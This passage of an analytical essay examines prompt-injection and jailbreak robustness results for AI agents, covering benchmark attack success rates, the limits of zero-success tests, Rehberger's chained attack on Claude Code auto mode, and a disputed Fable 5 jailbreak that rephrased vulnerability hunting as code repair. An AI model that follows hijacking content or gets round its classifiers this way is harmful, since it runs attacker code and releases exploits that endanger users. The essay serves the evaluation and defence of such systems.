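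The saved attacks had already succeeded in the competition, and some also worked on models that were not part of it, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Most of the 19 models tested on ART, including these two, broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten attempts.

Adaptive attackers wrote every attack in the benchmark, but the set is fixed. In its results, "15 attempts" means 15 attacks picked from that set, with no learning between attempts.

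The mix of attacks also changes, because weak models are hijacked more often and so contribute more attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks, or 1.6%, were found against Opus 4.5, and those found against the weakest models hardly ever work on a robust one. A new model about as robust as Opus 4.5 would therefore get a low score on this benchmark almost regardless of how it would do against people trying to break it. Opus 4.5 itself scored 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks, and probably a third or more of those were first found against it.

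Developers often keep only the attacks that worked on several models. This removes flukes, but it also removes any attack that exploits a weakness specific to one model, even though someone targeting that model could still use it.

Finally, the attacks in a benchmark can become ones that defences are designed to stop. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that each company receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models so that it can train defences on them. Gray Swan withholds the rest from the companies but shares all the attacks with AISI and CAISI. It also runs new rounds with new scenarios to keep the test current. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

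### Anthropic's results from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic reports its hijacking tests in system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has results for four surfaces. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, with extended thinking off.

| Surface | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
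|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Fixed, from ART | 100 | 14.8% | Not reported |
| Coding | Adaptive program | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | Adaptive program | 200 | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Browser | Adaptive program | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The safeguards in the last column scan what the agent reads, like the probe in auto mode. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers. The difference between 0% for coding and 85.7% for computer use can't be attributed to the type of task alone, because Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade for computer use after Opus 4.5 resisted the old one. Against the old version, Opus 4.6 without safeguards failed in 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios (7.1%). The stronger attacker was enough to raise that to 12 of 14 for the same model.

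The ART result shows a drawback of held-out tests. Opus 4.6 did worse on ART with extended thinking on than off (21.7% versus 14.8%), whereas earlier Claude models did better with it on. Anthropic couldn't find out why, because it had no access to the scenarios or to the model's answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that by May, attacks in the old browser test almost never succeeded against the model, so Anthropic had professional testers find new attacks in more complicated web environments. Anthropic kept 129 of these environments out of training and tried each ten times. When the model used extended thinking, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

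Anthropic calls this browser test adaptive, but the testers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on the other models. Opus 4.8 therefore faced fixed attacks, which Anthropic acknowledges may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. The comparison is also unfair to Opus 4.7, whose 40.0% comes from attacks made for it.

The May card also includes a test with live attackers, a one-week bounty run by Gray Swan. People attacked several unnamed models, including Opus 4.8, in 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could raise the success rate by repeating an attack. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products,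 but the other companies' models may have had some of their own protections.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 replaced ART with a benchmark from the Arena's first round of 2026. Claude models had done so well on ART for several releases that it no longer distinguished between them. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks, selected because they worked on many models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, both without added safeguards. Gray Swan had held further rounds in April and June, so newer attacks existed by the time Opus 5 came out.

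In the same 129 browser environments, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Without safeguards, the model failed in 11 of the environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a strong conclusion from the auto mode result, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone rewrote these attacks to get past Opus 5 or auto mode. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

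Anthropic warns in all three cards that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It cites Nasr and colleagues and reports adaptive tests as the remedy. However, the Shade attacker that tested Opus 5 on coding had been trained against older models and not against Opus 5, though it may still have revised its text during its 200 attempts. The live bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the model came out. At release, Opus 5 therefore had better published results than Opus 4.8 but less evidence from people trying to break it.

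### Which improvements are like for like

Across the three cards, the attack success rate in the browser goes from 0.3% for Opus 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, then down to 3.7% for Opus 5. The rise comes from the new test. The coding rate also rises, from 0% to 7.0%, because the test changed. Shade could no longer beat the latest models, and Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Anthropic warns readers not to compare those coding results with earlier cards. The browser results can't be compared with Anthropic's earlier test of Opus 4.5 either, because that test allowed 100 attempts per environment.

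Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared much more safely, because Anthropic reports both on the same scenarios. These are the results with extended thinking on:

| Surface and safeguards | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
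| Computer use, none | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, none | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The results without safeguards are good evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Opus 4.8 does. The improvement is large and appears on all three surfaces, but two things might exaggerate it. The attacks were developed against older models, so they may work better against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 5. Opus 4.8's browser figures without safeguards are also identical to those in the May card, which suggests that Anthropic copied them instead of rerunning the test. If the software around the model changed after the May test, some of the difference would come from that.

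The results with safeguards need more careful comparison because the safeguards changed between May and July. In May, Opus 4.8 with the safeguards then in use failed in 0.5% of browser attempts. In July, the same model on the same environments failed in 0.08% with auto mode, which also checks the agent's actions. Most of the apparent improvement from 0.5% to zero therefore came from the change in safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, always runs with the probes, even when auto mode is off. The July card has no browser result for Opus 5 with the probes but without auto mode, so a customer who doesn't use auto mode knows only that the rate should be between zero and 3.7%.

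Newer models are not always more robust. Against the same attackers, attempts succeeded more often on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7, both in coding with extended thinking (7.0% versus 2.3%) and in computer use (7.1% versus 0.5%). Anthropic says in the summary of the May card that its safeguards close this gap in practice. That is true in the browser, with the caveat about which model the attacks were made for, but not in computer use, where the rates with safeguards were 5.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.6% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 is better balanced because it mistakes harmless text for an attack less often, but it gives no false-alarm rates alongside these results.

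A model's robustness can also vary widely between surfaces. Claude Mythos 5 failed in under 1% of attempts in coding and computer use, but in 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in the browser, at 0.9%, but did worse than Opus 5 in computer use. For anyone choosing between these models, the most useful results are those for the surface they will use. The July figures don't cover Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since released.

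### What other developers disclose

VentureBeat, covering the Opus 4.6 card, singled out Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers and drew attention to the breakdown by surface, number of attempts and safeguard setting. This detail lets outsiders find weaknesses that an average would hide, but it also makes Anthropic look worse in places than a company that publishes less. If a rival publishes no figure for computer use, that is no reason to think its agent would do better than the 85.7% that Opus 4.6 recorded.

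Much of the public evidence about other companies' models comes from the competitions or from Anthropic. The Opus 5 card has results for several rivals on the benchmark from the Arena. This is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
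| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

An attacker with one attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference doesn't obviously favour Claude. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because the attacks came from a round in which participants had attacked that model.

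There are still reasons not to take the table as a ranking of security. Anthropic helped build the benchmark, though so did other developers. Anthropic doesn't report whether similar attacks were in Opus 5's training data, though it rules this out for the browser environments. The attacks are fixed, so the table shows how the models handle attacks that had worked on other models several months earlier. The Arena itself, where people attacked Claude directly, gives more independent support for the order. Claude models came first there too, although those were the older 4.5 models.

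Government testers can fill some of the gaps. CAISI reports that DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American ones to hijack and to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI chose which models to test and how, so the developer had no say in which results became public.

More companies are starting to use the same tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* includes both Shade and the Arena. Shared tests make comparison easier, but two companies' "Arena" results may come from different rounds, with different scenarios and attacks.

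Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other developers, in which people attack agents inside the production software that runs them. Most published results so far come from testing either a model without its safeguards or a product against old attacks. The bounty would test finished products, with their safeguards in place, against attackers who adapt.

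## Reading a zero or a small percentage

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code and published a test in which no attempt to hijack Claude succeeded. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs. Both results can be right, even though they seem to conflict.

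### What Trajectory Labs counted

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 held-out scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The 720 could be the number of attempts for each model or the total for all three. Readers can tell which from the other percentages in the announcement, which include results for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

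| System | Permission checks | Reported rate | Successes this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| The same three models | Off | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Off | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The 19.03% can't come from 240 attempts, because 45 successes would give 18.75% and 46 would give 19.17%. It matches 137 successes in 720. The 0.09% must come from more than 720 attempts, since one success in 720 would be 0.14%. Each model therefore faced 720 attempts in each mode.

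The second row matters most for judging auto mode. With the checks off, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even if auto mode made no difference, there was a one in four chance that both successes would fall in the unprotected runs. The zero is good evidence that these models resist attacks of this kind, but almost no evidence about what auto mode adds.

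Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' agents, which left out the safeguards in their browser extensions. The effect of the permission check is much easier to see with Codex, where Auto-review cut successes from 137 to 42.

The test also supports the claim that Claude did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these attacks. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 42 attacks that succeeded against Sol must have come from at least five scenarios, while Claude failed in none. But OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result.

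### How much a zero rules out

A test without a single success can't prove that the true rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true success rate were higher than about 0.4%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 720 attempts each would end without a success.

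That figure treats all 720 attempts as independent, but the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same task. If each attack either always works or never works, the last nine runs of each scenario add no information, and Trajectory Labs has only 72 independent observations. The bound is then about 4%, ten times as high.

The same calculation applies to the zero that led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection.

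| Test with safeguards on | Upper bound counting attempts | Upper bound counting scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs: 720 attempts per model, 72 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5: 1,290 attempts, 129 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The right answer usually lies between the two columns, depending on how much successes cluster. They clustered heavily in the browser test, where 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 environments. If every environment had been equally vulnerable, about 40 would have had at least one success. The more cautious column is therefore probably closer to the right answer.

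An invented example shows how the smaller bound can mislead. Suppose one in 50 of the scenarios Trajectory Labs might have written contains an attack that works 60% of the time, and the attacks in the rest never work. The true average success rate is 1.2%, three times the bound of 0.4%. But there is a 23% chance that 72 randomly chosen scenarios would include none of the dangerous ones, and all 720 attempts would then fail.

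Combining the results for the three Claude models doesn't help much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The combined total is 2,160 attempts without a success, which gives an upper bound of 0.14%. Splitting the results raises the bound. Anthropic also reports separate results for tasks where the agent reads text and those where it works from browser screenshots. If half the scenarios were browser tasks, zero successes on those 36 would give an upper bound of about 8%.

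All these bounds apply only to scenarios like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs could have run its 72 scenarios many more times and still learned nothing about attacks that work differently.

### Three successes in five runs

Rehberger found that an ordinary task could lead Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, through a series of harmless-looking steps that ended with it running an attacker's code on the user's computer. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a second version worked in three of five in one configuration and four of five in another. Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026) also reports five runs for each of the three variants.

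Rehberger warns that these samples are small. For three successes in five independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were at the low end, five runs would produce three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the high end, they would produce three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. For four successes in five, the interval is about 28% to over 99%.

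*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. That is the best of the three results, but it comes from only five runs. If Rehberger had run the attack 100 times and succeeded 60 times, the plausible range for the true success rate would have narrowed to roughly 50% to 70%.

However, the uncertainty makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust auto mode with hostile websites. Even if the true rate is 15%, an attacker who targets ten agents has about an 80% chance of taking over at least one. Five runs are far too few to measure the rate precisely, but they show that the attack can work and that its success was not a fluke.

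Rehberger's attack is consistent with the zero, because Trajectory Labs estimated an average over a collection of attacks, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that works. Crosley points out that Rehberger's attack wasn't in the 72 scenarios. If it had been, and had failed in all ten runs, the results would conflict, because an attack that works 60% of the time has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing ten times in a row.

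On one view, the two tests also involved different kinds of attack. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, first classed Rehberger's attack as prompt injection. On 30 August he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the exploit results from the nature of the environment the agent is exposed to.

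A probe that looks for hidden instructions has nothing to detect in an attack that contains none. Such an attack also falls outside a strict reading of Anthropic's claim, since Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection. But the outcome for the user is the same whether the attacker gave the agent instructions or set a trap for it, so a test of whether a malicious website can take over the agent needs to count both.

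The success rate also leaves out a second problem that Rehberger found. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program. Auto mode blocked that command, although it had let the agent start the program. A table of successes and failures would record these runs the same way as runs in which Claude noticed nothing.

### The comparison with an average user

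Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that it is at least as safe as an average user who approves each action by hand. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also tested how people respond to dangerous requests.

A coding study used 1,053 paid professional testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

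With this many testers, chance could shift either percentage by only about two points. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as people do at work. They might have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because none of their own files were at risk. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same, which supports Anthropic's explanation that people get tired of reading the requests.

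The evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm happens overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Without the number of sessions behind each percentage, nobody can calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

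Before Rehberger published his attack, Willison had accepted that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the zero result. He worried more about outsiders planting instructions for an agent than about the agent's accidents, and the study with paid testers included no such attacker.

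Rehberger's attack doesn't overturn the comparison with an average user, because a person clicking through requests would probably also approve steps that each look harmless. Nobody seems to have tested this, so the comparison has very little support for disguised commands, though it has good support for plainly dangerous ones.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it didn't treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. According to both Crosley and Хакер, Anthropic explained that auto mode is a convenience feature and doesn't guarantee protection against attacks built from harmless-looking steps. Crosley adds that Anthropic considers operating system isolation and limits on network access the real barrier. Both accounts rely on Rehberger's description of the exchange.

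Rehberger thinks this response is inconsistent with how the zero was publicized. Crosley thinks the response was honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic's announcement warned that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying, some weeks earlier, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A user who had heard that and then read about the zero could reasonably have expected more than a convenience feature.

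Anthropic's March post describes sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to an isolated area, as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Auto mode appeals to many people because it saves them that work.

### Four miss rates for one safeguard

Anthropic has published several figures for how often auto mode lets something dangerous through. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one of them, 17% for production traffic. Differences in what the tests contained explain the gap between this figure and a result of zero.

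| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic, as reported by spring 2026 | Dangerous actions in real use | 17% |
| Study with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's pilot, after improvements | Synthetic attacks inserted into records of coding sessions | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs | Hijacking attempts on a working agent | 0% |

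The first three rows measure how often the classifier misses a dangerous action it is given. In the last row, the classifier is given a dangerous action only if an attack first gets past the model. The models stopped nearly every attack, so a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions could easily have produced the same zero.

The overall miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%, combines Apollo's held-out attacks with the ones Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. The held-out result is more useful to an outsider. In that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

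For their independent test, Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts covering another kind of case, in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted extent or risk of the action isn't. For example, an agent might have permission to delete old files without being told which ones count as old. None of the four rates in the table isolates this situation, so they can't be used to predict how auto mode will handle it.

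### What happens when attackers try again

An attack success rate that is small for one attempt can become large when attackers keep trying. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on the ART benchmark of saved attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

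The table compares these figures with two calculations. The first assumes that every attempt on every target has the same independent 4.7% chance of success. The second assumes that attempts succeed 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets and never on the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | All targets equally vulnerable | Some targets never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
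| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Thirty-seven percent of targets survived 100 attempts. Fewer than 1% would have if all targets had been equally vulnerable, so Opus 4.5 must have been much easier to attack in some situations than in others. Attacks also differ, and if many of the 100 attempts used similar attacks, a model that resisted the first would probably resist most of the others.

Some uses of the agent may be much safer than the average of 4.7% per attempt suggests, but attacks succeed more often than that against the vulnerable ones, so a company with a vulnerable use can't rely on the average.

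The second calculation fits the results well, but that doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are safe, because three measurements can't show whether a target never gives way or only rarely does. If each attempt on one of these targets had a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, only about 5% of them would fall within 100 attempts, which would barely change the table, but 39% would fall within 1,000.

These attempts involve no learning, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that determined attackers with enough time to target specific weaknesses would probably do better. It presented the results as progress and said it was not claiming to have solved the problem.

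A single attack succeeds less often against newer models, but repeated attempts still raise the success rate. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from Gray Swan's newer indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. Going from one attempt to 15 raises the success rate from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5 and from 0.5% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, the rates after 15 would be about 3% and 7%, so here too some targets seem to be more vulnerable than others.

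A safeguard can also lower an attack's success rate per attempt without stopping a persistent attacker. In the computer-use test in the Opus 4.5 card, added safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1%, with extended thinking on. But after 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 12 of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 13 of 14 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The safeguards would still help against an attacker who gets only one attempt, such as someone whose web page the agent visits once.

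An article can also attribute figures to the wrong test. VentureBeat presented 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In Anthropic's system card, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 in coding, with extended thinking on, is 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. Someone using the article to choose a coding agent would have thought the model far more vulnerable than the coding test found.

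Willison describes Anthropic's chart as showing "prompt-injection style attacks", which could refer to either of two sets of ART results in the system card. One set covers attacks through outside content, and the other adds attacks by the user and has higher success rates. A reader who wants to compare the 63.0% with a later model's rate has to find out which set it belongs to.

### What a reported rate must state

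An attack success rate can be interpreted only if whoever publishes it also states:

- **The system:** the model, the software version, the reasoning setting and the safeguards that were on. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, and by early September Crosley was describing version 2.1.259, with new rules for auto mode.
- **The attacks:** who wrote them, which model they were developed against, and whether the attacker could change them after a failure.
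- **The definition of success:** what had to happen, and who or what judged it.
- **The counts:** the number of successes and the total, with any exclusions. Anthropic gives between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each figure in its browser test of Opus 4.5, and counts only attacks that the agent actually came across.
- **The spread:** how many attempts each target received, and how many targets gave way at least once.
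- **The baseline:** the result for the same attacks with the safeguard switched off.

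## Grading how serious a bypass is

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight, whether the attacker got a working exploit or information found in a textbook. Asking only "was it jailbroken?" also ignores that difference. In June 2026, people gave opposite answers to that question about Claude Fable 5. The US government acted on one of those answers, and customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

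### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if a request set off its classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

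Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model, and the separate classifiers had kept working.

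Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Later that month, Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counts refusal training among those safeguards. By that definition, talking Fable 5 out of a refusal is a jailbreak, though perhaps a worthless one. The spokesperson used a stricter definition that excludes attacks that yield nothing dangerous. With a scale of severity, both sides could agree that the attack bypassed the refusal training and then argue about how much that mattered.

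The second claim came from researchers at Amazon and had much larger consequences. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the technology site Techzine, they had rephrased a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code.

The government learned of their report and, on the evening of 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

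On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### Why Anthropic called the bypass minor

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three grades, according to what they unblock:

- A minor jailbreak gets through only to requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, or sometimes to ambiguous ones.
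- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour that is really dangerous.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the lowest grade. For the Amazon report, it gave two reasons.

The first is that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. A jailbreak adds no danger if an attacker can get the same result from a model that doesn't need one.

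The Kimi result is the most persuasive part of this comparison. Kimi's developer has released the model openly, so an attacker can run it privately, where nobody can close the account or add a classifier. GPT-5.5 is a less convincing example of a weak model. Meserole (2026), who directs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, named it in testimony alongside Mythos as a model with extraordinary performance on cybersecurity tasks. A flaw that GPT-5.5 can find is within reach of other attackers, but it isn't necessarily easy to find.

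The second reason is that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only requests in this margin, for work that defenders do every day. By that account, it did not get past the protections against harmful requests.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It believes every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over any such jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its objection is a good argument against treating every bypass alike, but doesn't establish that this one was harmless.

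Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's view. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the two weakest and none on the two strongest, one of which was Fable 5. Techzine also agreed that the Amazon bypass was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

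### The case against that grade

The exploit code is hard to fit into the safety margin. Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should block, published after Fable 5 returned, makes an allowance for vulnerabilities that other models can also find, but not for exploits, and Anthropic says explicitly that it blocks their automatic generation. Perhaps a short demonstration doesn't count as an exploit, but Anthropic doesn't draw that distinction. On a plain reading of the list, Fable 5 did one thing that the classifiers were meant to prevent. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the exploit code first appeared in its account of 30 June.

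The comparison with weaker models also depends on the tasks. Anthropic tested those models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It describes these vulnerabilities as relatively simple, and all competent models perform similarly on easy flaws.

Suppose a collection of programs contains 40 flaws. The weaker models find 15 of them, and an unguarded Mythos 5 finds 35. If Fable 5 finds only the same 15 when someone uses the technique, the bypass gives attackers nothing new. If it finds 33, the bypass is serious. A demonstration on one of the 15 easy flaws would look the same in both cases, so testers have to try the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

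Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts each model in the comparison had, whether anyone told it where to look, or how many false leads it produced along with the real flaws. If one model lists five suspected flaws and another lists 200, and both lists contain the same real one, an expert has far fewer to check with the first. Anthropic's later severity scale accounts for this by lowering a jailbreak's score when its rate of false alarms is high. The same adjustment should apply to the models used for comparison.

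A third difficulty is that Anthropic graded its own failure. It chose the comparison models, ran the tests and decided what counted as the same result, while its best public product was off the market. Gleave describes this as the usual arrangement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and says the companies listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee they will act. FAR.AI found no jailbreak of Fable 5 in its own tests, so this complaint is not simply hostility towards Anthropic.

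Neither Amazon nor the government seems to have published its own assessment of the bypass. Anthropic says that it reviewed the evidence with both, and that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agree that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but the summary comes from the company under review and includes no figures. The government's decision to lift the controls is better evidence, because officials had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. But they made it after Anthropic had built the new classifier, so they may have accepted the argument about weaker models or may only have been satisfied with the fix.

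I think the last objection is the strongest. A narrow bypass may be the first visible sign of a wider weakness. The technique presented a search for vulnerabilities as repair work, which the classifiers are supposed to allow. If they can't tell the two apart for simple flaws, they may not do better with difficult ones, where the request might look the same. Early partial successes can also lead to much better attacks, as they did when Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel.

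Narrow jailbreaks can also be more dangerous than the term suggests. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because attackers can do little with them. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants a general assistant for crime, but someone who needs one exploit for one target doesn't need the technique to work for anything else.

I think the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of what the Amazon researchers obtained, which was probably worth little to an attacker. The evidence is much weaker for the claim that the same technique couldn't have produced more.

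### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the reported behaviour, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

This figure measures how often the classifier stopped a technique that Anthropic had trained it to stop. It shows that the repair worked, but it is almost no evidence of how the classifier would handle a new attack. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the percentage is based on, or how much their wording varied. A more informative test would tell new attackers how the classifier works, ask them to get the same behaviour from Fable 5 in any way they could, and record how long they needed. CAISI tested the new safeguards and may have run a similar test, but no such result is public.

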